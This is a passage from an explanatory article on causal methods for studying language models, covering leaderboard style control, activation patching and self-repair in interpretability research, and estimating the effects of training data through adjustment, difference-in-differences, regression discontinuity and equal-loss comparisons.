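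Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking switched to the uncontrolled version by default in August 2025 because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting some votes for a preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. These corrections are less likely than length control to remove real quality, because neither an answer's position nor the source of the earlier conversation is part of the answer itself.

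Both rankings are useful. The uncontrolled one is more relevant to someone who will use a model with its default settings, while the controlled one is a rough guide for someone who plans to limit the length of its answers. A large gap between a model's two ranks is a reason to read some of its long answers and see what the extra words add.

Scale AI also controls for length and formatting, as well as loading time. In its September 2025 results, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second to seventh. Voters tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But thinking takes time and can also improve an answer, and the thinking versions of Claude did better on harder prompts. Controlling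 for loading time may therefore remove part of the benefit of thinking, even if voters don't care how long they wait.

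## How can a part of the network be shown to carry an effect from input to output?

A researcher can overwrite a mediator inside a network exactly and rerun the model, which measures direct and indirect effects without the assumptions that observational studies need. Answer length is harder to change on its own, because an evaluator has to rewrite an answer to shorten it, and the rewriting may change more than the length. Even inside a network, the measured effects depend on which value replaces the original and on whether the rest of the network can change in response.

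### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the parts of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical next word divided by that of the stereotypical one. For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They defined every effect as a proportional change, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or roughly 93.

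To find out which components of the network carry this effect, they kept the prompt about the nurse but set a neuron or an attention head to the value it has when the prompt says "man". The resulting change in the output is the natural indirect effect from the untreated state. To measure the natural direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" and kept the component at its "nurse" value. The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The attention head experiments used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replaced "she" with "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming".

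In the small version of GPT-2, 10 of the 144 attention heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144, and about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons. Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so a small set can match the whole network partly because the remaining contributions cancel out.

The separate effects of the heads added up to nearly their joint effect, with a gap of at most 11.3%. For the neurons in GPT-2 small, however, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, and they report that their results hold under other measures of bias. But some of the gap for neurons could come from measuring bias as a ratio. If ten neurons each doubled the ratio independently, their separate effects would sum to 10, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1,024,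 an effect of 1,023.

The direct and indirect effects of the heads also roughly added up to the total effect. Both are measured from the untreated state, so they add up this way only when the heads and the rest of the model interact little on average. Other behaviours involve much more interaction between the two.

### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure that most researchers now use. To find the parts of a model that deal with which landmark a prompt is about, a researcher would:

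1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the landmark, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let all later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", usually in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.
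5. Restore the component, repeat with the next one, and average over many pairs of prompts.

The choice of prompts replaces statistical adjustment. The Louvre prompt has the same language and grammar as the Colosseum prompt, so neither can explain a change in the output. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead find the parts that respond to the language. However, patching shows no effect for a component that handles something the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place, even if the model needs that component to answer.

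Researchers also use ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input. This is less specific, because it disrupts everything the component carries. Setting activations to zero can also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

### Two directions, two effects

The prompt that produces the behaviour is called clean (X = 1), and the other is called corrupted (X = 0). Copying a component's clean value into the corrupted run measures its indirect effect from the untreated state, which shows whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the corrupted value into the clean run measures the effect from the treated state, which shows whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

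The two can disagree completely, as in the earlier example where either the cause or the mediator was enough for the outcome. In a network, this means that M is a backup that copies X, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

| Run | X | M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the clean M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with the corrupted M | 1 | 0 | 1 |

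Inserting the clean M has an effect of 1, but inserting the corrupted M has an effect of 0. A researcher who inserted only the corrupted M would therefore conclude that M plays no part, even though M alone would be enough to produce the output.

A large restoring effect can also be misleading about where in the network the computation happens. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, but of these, only the neuron's clean value is enough to restore it. That value already reflects the clean head and words, so inserting it also restores their contribution.

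Path patching is more precise than ordinary patching because it changes only what one component passes to one other component, so it can measure path-specific effects. It can show whether component A affects the output through component B, or directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

### When later parts compensate

Real language models contain something close to the backup in the table. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer causes another to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, although it doesn't require the network to detect damage, because later layers just compute from the altered activations that reach them. Mueller and colleagues note in their survey that causality researchers use the term preemption when a component matters only after an earlier one is gone.

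In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next word with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

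Possibly 30% of the apparent repair came from normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a useful head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies what remains. Even a head in the last layer can therefore seem partly repaired.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small on prompts like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs as well lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

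Removing the three heads lowers performance by 0.28 if the backups can respond and by about 0.85 if they can't. With the removal as the cause and the backups' response as the mediator, the first number is a total effect and the second is a natural direct effect. Someone who plans to delete the heads needs the total effect, but the direct effect is a better guide to how much the intact model was relying on them.

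An idle backup head is hard to find because removing it from an intact model has no effect, as with an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the known heads first, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other head. This works because when two routes are interchangeable, removing either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, but removing the second after the first eliminates it.

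In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, as a control, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads they removed, not just on how much they disrupted the model. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between the method's scores and separately measured repair averaged only 0.12.

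It may be wrong to think of backups as switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect that a statement's truth had on the answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed, in steps, the signal from these neurons and measured how much 81 later parts contributed to the right answer.

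In 68 of the 81 parts, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and in 52 of those it rose as the signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts counterweights, and many of them opposed the right answer in the intact model. On this account, an ablation reduces opposition that was already there rather than activating anything.

The results from GPT-2 small fit this account fairly well, because the backups already contributed 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed any heads, and this contribution grew gradually as more heads were removed. But the main evidence comes from a single task, with the answer read at a single word. On the Mary and John task, three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test did not follow the rule.

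### Holding attention patterns fixed

Anthropic's attribution graphs hold a mediator fixed by design. Each graph shows how features on the words of one prompt influence later features and the output. To build it, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which do a similar job using features that are easier to interpret, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. These contributions add up only if the steps between features are linear, and attention is not linear.

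At each word, an attention head gives a weight to every word so far and copies information from those words in proportion to their weights. It calculates the weights by scoring each word and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If researchers freeze the weights at their values from the original run, the head's output is a simple weighted sum, so doubling a feature doubles its contribution.

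But features also influence the attention scores, and freezing the attention weights blocks this influence from affecting the output. The attention pattern is a mediator between earlier features and the output, so the graph shows only the effects that don't pass through changes in the pattern.

Suppose an attention head gives two words scores of 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head copies a value of 1 from the first word and 0 from the second, so its output is 0.88. Suppose also that the score of 2 comes entirely from a feature that marks the first word as a name, and that this feature doesn't change what the head copies. Removing the feature makes both scores 0, and the output falls to 0.50. If the attention weights are frozen at 0.88 and 0.12, the output stays at 0.88 when the feature is removed.

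*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a graph of a model's computation can leave out much of how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer. That link is real, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another.

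The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph linked the "B" beside 1945 to the answer "B", but it did not show why the model chose B over the other two, which is what one would most want to know.

In a third case, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both graphs led back to features on the word "banana", none of which clearly explained the difference. The two answers depended on different groups of heads, one that attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another that did so when it clashed.

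### Explaining where the model attends

The method that Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025 breaks each attention score down into pairs of features. If q and k are the activations at the current word and an earlier word, the score is qᵀWk, where W is a matrix that combines two sets of the head's weights. A sparse autoencoder expresses q as a sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and k as a sum of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Multiplying out gives

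score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and for what the autoencoder misses

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. The researchers also calculate how much of each link in the graph passes through each head, to identify which heads' scores to examine.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier passed information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only from the calculation of attention scores in selected heads, roughly 3–10% of the model's total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature acts through attention, since the intervention did not change the information that the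 heads copy.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads matched a "correct answer" feature on option B with a feature indicating that the model was about to give a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this account by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on B and adding it to A or C, and the results supported it. They could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because the autoencoder missed some of the relevant information.

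Self-repair also occurred in the Aunt Sally experiment. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the unsteered heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when the steered heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads attend to it instead, although they haven't studied this in detail. Freezing the patterns prevents this and any other change in where the unsteered heads attend. The number of heads "responsible" for a behaviour therefore depends on whether the others can adapt. The larger number is the relevant one for suppressing the behaviour in a model in normal use.

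The attention weight on a word depends on how its score compares with the other words' scores. Adding 1 to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so a pair of features can contribute a lot to a score without affecting where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address it by measuring contributions to the weight itself. They then remove the largest contributions one by one until the weight drops below a threshold. On the Mary and John task, their graphs for a Gemma model contained 87 components on average, compared with 688 for an earlier method that did not account for the other words' scores.

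These experiments can show that a head carries an effect on a given kind of prompt, but not what the head does in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined the multiple-choice head on a broad range of text and found that none of its strongest activations came from multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that it helps the model repeat whatever earlier content is relevant. The earlier result still holds for multiple-choice questions, but disabling the head to change how the model answers them would probably affect much of its other behaviour.

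### How much the estimates vary

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by scoring every connection on many inputs, averaging the scores, and keeping the connections that score highest. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a faster gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

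An average can still be reliable despite this spread. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But choosing a circuit also involves a cutoff, and many connections may lie close to it, so small errors can change which ones are included.

To test how much the circuit found depends on the sample of inputs, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from their inputs and repeated the search on each, using fast approximations. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits with 25 connections each would get this score if they shared 18. Results were more stable when the prompts were paraphrased, averaging 0.80.

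The settings of the search can matter even more. The researchers tried seven combinations of settings for a Llama model on a task about choosing a later year. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, yet one of these six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the researchers' reference circuit. A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well is therefore not necessarily the only one that does.

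Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. But this measure of overlap weights all connections equally, so a circuit could fail the test because its minor connections varied, even if its core stayed the same.

Some of the variation between circuits reflects real differences between prompts. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that in GPT-2 small the circuit depended heavily on the order in which the two names appeared. Averaging over both orders could produce a circuit that describes neither, so it would make more sense to report the two groups separately than to collect more data for a more precise average.

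### Choosing what counts as a mediator

The results also depend on the size of the parts a researcher tests. Mueller and colleagues compare the options by how few parts an explanation needs, how widely it applies, how little else the parts do, and how faithful it is to the original model.

| Mediator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | Carries many kinds of information at once |
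| Neuron or attention head | Already a part of the model, and easy to list | Often has several unrelated roles |
| Direction in activation space | Can correspond to a single concept | Finding it usually takes extra training, and the model may not use it |

A whole layer can be too large to be informative. Everything passes through it, so replacing all its activations with those from another prompt produces that prompt's output. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, whatever the behaviour. Vig and colleagues' joint effect for all neurons equals the total effect for the same reason, so this equality isn't a finding about gender bias.

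Single heads are difficult to test because they can have unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line of text. It also links the pieces of long words, and the two pieces into which the model splits a year such as 1776. Disabling this head to study line breaks would therefore interfere with the other two jobs as well.

Directions can separate such roles, so Mueller and colleagues recommend them as a starting point for explaining behaviour. A whole layer may be enough for someone who only wants to know where to edit a model.

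### Is the topic of a conversation a confounder?

Confounding becomes a problem again when researchers estimate the effects of components without overwriting anything. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) studied which MLPs are responsible for toxic replies. They were concerned that, because topics such as politics attract toxic language, a component that merely handles politics could look like a source of toxicity. They therefore weighted the prompts to adjust for topic when estimating each MLP's indirect effect from ordinary runs. In both models tested, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, the adjustment spread responsibility for toxicity more evenly across the MLPs.

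Their causal graph has an arrow from topic to prompt and another from topic straight to the toxicity of the reply. The second arrow is hard to justify, because the model receives only the prompt. If the cause is the whole prompt, topic can affect the reply only through the prompt, so it isn't a confounder of the prompt's total effect. The researchers also calculated topic from the prompts themselves, by sorting them into three clusters of similar text, so adjusting for topic mostly restricts the comparison to prompts that resemble each other.

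Topic can still be a confounder for a narrower question, such as whether insulting language in the prompt makes the reply more toxic. People may use more insults when they write about politics, and political content may also make the reply more toxic independently of the insults. Topic would then be a common cause of the insults and the toxicity.

Topic can also confound the second half of the path, from a component to the reply. A political prompt may activate the MLP under study and also raise toxicity through other parts of the network. If the researcher only observes the MLP's activations, this creates a false association between them and toxic replies. Adjusting for topic removes some of it, but tone, length and every other property of a prompt can confound the path in the same way. Adjusting for all of them is impossible because the prompt determines the activations, so holding every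 property fixed would leave no variation to compare. Fotouhi and colleagues recognise this problem and try to reduce it by compressing the prompts and the activations to 25 numbers each.

Activation patching is a simpler solution. A researcher can choose two prompts on the same topic, only one of which leads to a toxic reply, and copy an MLP's activations from one run to the other. Because both prompts share a topic, the topic can't account for the result. Disabling the same MLP on harmless political prompts would show whether it handles politics more generally.

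Fotouhi and colleagues leave the test of disabling components to future work, so it isn't clear why toxicity looked less localised after the adjustment. The adjustment may have removed a false association, but if a few MLPs do carry the effect of political content on toxicity, it would have hidden part of what those MLPs do. Toxicity rates also differed little between clusters, from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz, which limits how much topic, as they measured it, could have confounded the results.

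## Can the effect of training data be estimated from models that already exist?

Existing models can give good estimates of some narrow effects of training data, such as how much training on a document improves a model's predictions of it. They are much less informative about broad effects, such as how a large body of medical text changes a model's advice. A researcher can rerun a finished network with one activation changed, but changing its training data means training it again. Many researchers therefore look for useful comparisons in past training runs. These comparisons can be misleading if the models or documents also differ in other ways, or if the researcher controls for something that the data changed.

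### The ideal experiment

König and colleagues define effects relative to a training recipe ψ, which covers everything the developer controls. For a change a and an outcome y, the effect is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ means no change. This is the average effect from before, for one particular recipe. In the medical case, measuring it directly would mean training many models with the medical text and many without.

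The effect may not carry over to another training recipe. König and colleagues cite work in which the best choice of training data changed when researchers varied other training settings. Researchers also have to specify the change fully, including whether the medical text replaces other text or is added to it. Replacing other text keeps the total number of tokens fixed, but the effect then includes the loss of that text. If the medical text is added, the model also trains for longer.

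Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of processors, so a developer may only be able to train one once. Experiments that need less compute use a smaller model, or fine-tune instead of pretraining, and can give a different answer than retraining the large model would. For example, fine-tuning experiments tend to overstate how much private data a model leaks, because they usually repeat the data several times, whereas pretraining often uses it only once.

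### Comparing published models

Calendar time, the confounder in the earlier example of computing power and benchmark scores, shows how hard it is to learn from published models instead. When the supposed cause is a newer architecture, König and colleagues describe this back-door path:

architecture ← calendar time → training data → benchmark score

Adjusting for calendar time would block the path, but it requires old and new architectures from the same period. Adjusting for the training data would also block it, but developers often keep the mix secret, even when they publish the weights. König and colleagues describe a workaround in which other researchers fine-tuned every model on data relevant to the test, so that all had some preparation. The comparison then measures how well the models adapt to the test rather than what pretraining taught them.

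For an analyst who studies the effect of medical text, the data are now the cause, and architecture lies on the back-door path (medical text ← calendar time → architecture → answers). The analyst can adjust for architecture as long as the developer didn't choose it because of the medical text. But there are few well-documented large models, so analysts often pool different model families. The resulting estimate is an average over many training recipes and may not be right for any one of them.

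### Comparing documents within one run

A single training run avoids most of these differences, because all its documents pass through the same architecture. The researcher compares documents the model trained on with documents it didn't. This comparison assumes no interference, meaning that training on one document doesn't change the outcome for another. The assumption is strictly false, since every document changes the same weights.

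How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 medical documents. Each document raises the log-probability of its own text (the logarithm of the probability the model gives that text) by 4, and that of every other medical document by 0.01. If these gains are additive, each document in the training set gains 4 + 999 × 0.01 = 13.99, and each medical document outside it gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

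The difference is 3.99, which is almost exactly how much one document improves the model's performance on that document's text. But removing all 1,000 documents would reduce its performance on each of them by 13.99. The comparison cancels out what the model learns from the documents about medicine in general, which is probably what affects its answers to patients.

### Adjusting for confounders: word co-occurrence

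Elazar and colleagues, whose birthplace example came up earlier, tested BERT and similar early language models, which fill in a missing word. They wanted to know whether these models pick a name's most frequent partner in the training text (for Barack Obama, Chicago) whatever the sentence asks. In their graph, the number of times two names appear together determines which place ranks first, and it also shapes the training text in other ways:

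top rank ← co-occurrence count → training text → prediction

They therefore adjusted for the count, in four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of names shares a sentence in the training text, and sort the counts into five bins.
2. Match the most frequent partner of each name with the next most frequent. For the browser Safari, these were Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256).
3. Have the model complete sentences about the real relation and about different ones, such as "Safari was sold to ...".
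4. Within each bin, compare how often the model names the top partner and the runner-up, then average over the bins.

For BERT-base, being the top partner raised the chance of being named by 18.5 percentage points. Across 25 versions trained with different random seeds, the average was 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Untrained networks with random weights showed effects within half a point of zero. The average combines relations with very different effects, from almost nothing for people's occupations to 58 points for the manufacturers of products.

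Changing a place's rank while keeping its own count fixed means changing a rival's count. The estimate therefore describes what would happen if the training text mentioned Obama with Washington more often than with Chicago. It does not describe the effect of deleting mentions of Chicago, because the count is part of that cause and adjusting for it would hide some of the effect.

The result also holds only if there are no unrecorded confounders, an assumption Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. A person's name could be one such confounder. Someone with an Italian name is more likely to appear alongside Rome, and a model may predict Rome because of what it learned from *other* Italian names. That would create an association between co-occurrence and prediction even if this person's own co-occurrences had no influence.

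Interference is a problem for another of their estimates. They asked whether seeing an exact sentence makes a model more likely to complete it correctly, and found an effect of only 3 points for BERT-base. They compared two phrasings of the same fact, one that appeared in the training text and one that didn't. In one example, the model correctly placed Edmonton in Alberta under both phrasings. The method counts this as no effect, although the model may have learned to complete both from the sentence in the training text.

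Two later papers found similar associations in newer models, but neither rules out a common cause. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between how often two names appear together and how close the model's encoding of the relation is to linear. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, from early in training, the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it.

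*Rewriting History* (2025) tests this more directly by editing the data. It starts from a saved checkpoint of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, replaces documents that mention both names, and continues training. This affects between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Replacing every document that mentions *either* name affects 17.3% to 43.7%, which also removes a lot of other content. Any change that follows this broader replacement should therefore be compared with a matched random control, which replaces the same number of documents chosen at random.

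### Comparing changes over time: memorisation

Adjustment requires a record of every confounder. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, does not need records of confounders whose influence stays constant over time. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text affects the model's ability to predict it.

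Texts in the training set may differ from held-out ones, for instance because developers removed duplicates from only one of the two sets:

in the training set ← kind of text → log-probability

The method therefore compares how much each group changes, starting from the last checkpoint before the model saw the training texts:

effect = (change for trained texts) − (change for held-out texts)

Suppose a model's average log-probability for a batch of texts rises from −100 to −90 after it trains on them, while its average for held-out texts rises from −98 to −93. The trained texts gained 10 and the held-out texts 5, so the estimated effect is 5. Comparing only the final values would give 3, because the trained texts were harder to predict from the start.

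The main assumption is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. The groups can start at different levels. The assumption could fail if some held-out texts have copies in the training set, because training on a copy would improve the model's prediction of the held-out text. The method would then underestimate memorisation.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. They measured 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points during the first pass through the data. The immediate effect of training on a text was larger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate. This effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest had no detectable lasting memory of the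 texts.

By the end of the first pass, many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the model remembered the most recent ones best. So the effect of a text depends on when the model sees it, as well as on what it contains. (Pythia's developers had found no effect of order. Lesci and colleagues suspect the findings differ because the studies used different measures and statistical methods.) Each estimate came from only about 100 sequences, so some remaining effects may have gone undetected. A model can also forget the wording of a medical article but still give different advice because of it.

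Researchers who control a training run can insert texts themselves. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) does this for many experiments in one pretraining run, with material that includes fictional facts and benchmark questions. Choosing the inserted texts at random removes confounding, but the experiments could still interfere with one another because all the texts affect the same weights.

### Using an arbitrary cutoff: tokenisation

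A cutoff chosen in advance can also create a fair comparison. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses one to study how a model's training text is split into tokens, rather than which text it is trained on. If a model's vocabulary contains "hello", the word is one token. Otherwise it might be split into "he" and "llo". The paper examines how this changes the probability that the model gives to the word.

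Simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because common words are more likely to get a token and are also easier to predict:

in the vocabulary ← frequency → log-probability

The usual algorithms add tokens one at a time, in a fixed order, and stop at a size the developer has chosen, such as 32,000. The candidates ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but only the first gets its own token. In a regression discontinuity design, the researchers fit a line through the log-probabilities on both sides and estimate the jump at the cutoff:

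log-probability = f(rank) + ψ · (1 if in the vocabulary, 0 if not)

Here ψ is the effect, and f is the gradual change with rank. The estimate relies on continuity, meaning that the average log-probability would not jump at that rank without the difference in tokens.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the estimates at the cutoff were −7.72 with a token and −10.60 without. This difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. With 850 million parameters, the difference was around 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 candidates around the cutoff, but was stable once they used at least 1,000 on each side.

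Strictly, the result holds only near the cutoff, although the trend on either side was nearly flat. Interference is possible here too, because giving "hello" its own token means that "he" and "llo" appear less often in training, which could affect other words that contain them. The method avoids a second training run, but it requires a record of which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. Developers seldom publish this, so few existing models can be used, and Lesci and colleagues had to train their own.

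### Variables that the data change

For broad effects, analysts still have to compare different runs, and they need to decide which recorded variables to adjust for. The earlier rule for total effects gives these answers:

| Recorded variable | Could the data have changed it? | When estimating the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | Not if the developer fixed them first | Adjust if they are linked to the choice of data |
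| Number of training tokens | Yes, if the developer added text without removing any | Decide whether longer training is part of the effect |
| Training loss | Yes | Leave out |
| Checkpoint score | Only if the checkpoint came after the data | Adjust for earlier scores, leave out later ones |
| General capability | Yes | Leave out |

Training loss is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A model's weights determine both its loss and its answers, so loss is a proxy for the mediator and doesn't itself cause the answers. Other choices, such as how well the engineers tuned the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), also affect both loss and answers. Adjusting for loss can therefore create the same false path that made a helpful dataset look harmful in the earlier linear example.

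Good developers tend to have both good data and good models, so a comparison of models should control for the developer's skill. General capability, often measured as an average over many benchmarks, is a risky control because the data may affect it too. Medical text, for example, might teach a model to weigh evidence, which would raise its scores on non-medical benchmarks. An earlier model from the same developer is a safer indication of skill, because the new data can't have changed it.

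### Comparing models at equal loss

Analysts sometimes deliberately compare models at equal loss to find out what effects the training data have besides lowering the loss. Whether there are any depends on which aspect of the data they vary.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or number of training tokens. On four of the tasks, including the MMLU exam and the maths test GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved.

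Training these models on more data lowered their loss, and their scores improved as the loss fell. An analyst who adjusted for loss would therefore find that the amount of data has almost no effect, because the adjustment removes the improvement that came through lower loss.

The *kind* of data does have an effect at equal loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) retrained models with one part of the recipe changed and plotted their loss on one text against their loss on another text or on test questions. A model traces a curve on this plot as it trains. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing the model's size or optimiser settings left it on the same curve, changing its tokeniser or architecture usually moved the curve only slightly, and changing the training data moved it substantially.

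The results include two models that happen to have almost equal loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both use the Mamba architecture, have 421 million parameters, and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection (here without its copyrighted parts), and the other on C4, a collection of web pages.

| Loss on | Model trained on the Pile | Model trained on C4 |
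|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| C4 | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.13 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.51 | 5.04 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| PIQA (practical physics) | 4.14 | 3.73 |

The Pile model did better on exam questions and the C4 model on the two tests of common sense, so the data affected what the models were good at in ways that their loss on FineWeb-Edu didn't capture. But the models have equal loss only on FineWeb-Edu. An analyst who matched them by their loss on C4 or the Pile would compare different checkpoints and could reach a different conclusion. Du and colleagues warn that losses measured on different training sets are not directly comparable, and suggest using a public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

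Models trained on the same data to the same loss can still behave differently. *Nexus* (2026) reports a new optimiser that leaves the pretraining loss almost unchanged but improves results on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. Some models with similar loss performed differently on later tasks, and a model with lower loss sometimes did worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had seen no such effect, but they tried only two values of weight decay. So when two companies' models have equal loss but different scores, the optimiser may be the cause rather than the data.

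In an experiment, researchers can compare datasets at equal loss by training a model on each until the loss reaches a chosen value, as a developer might do in practice. The difference between the resulting models is the total effect of the dataset under that stopping rule, and the only bias to worry about comes from how the experimenter measures loss. This is the right comparison for a developer who can make up for a higher loss by training longer. It also helps to test whether a dataset contained benchmark questions, since these would raise the benchmark score more than expected from the loss.

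Comparing models at equal loss is wrong for a developer with a fixed budget, because it gives a dataset no credit for lowering the loss faster. It is also risky with published models, because their training was not deliberately stopped at a common loss. A company with worse data may have reached the same loss through better engineering, which can also affect the model's answers. An analyst who uses published models anyway should at least compare ones with the same architecture and optimiser settings, and check whether the result holds when loss is measured on several different texts.

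## What does deleting training examples and retraining show?

Deleting training examples and retraining shows how much a behaviour depends on those examples when the rest of the data stay the same. Researchers train both models, one with the examples and one without, so they don't need to find comparable published models. But if other examples teach the same thing, deleting any one group may change nothing, even when the data as a whole cause the behaviour.

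### Leave-one-out retraining

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define the effect of removing a set of examples S from a dataset D as

τ(S) = E[B(D)] − E[B(D without S)]

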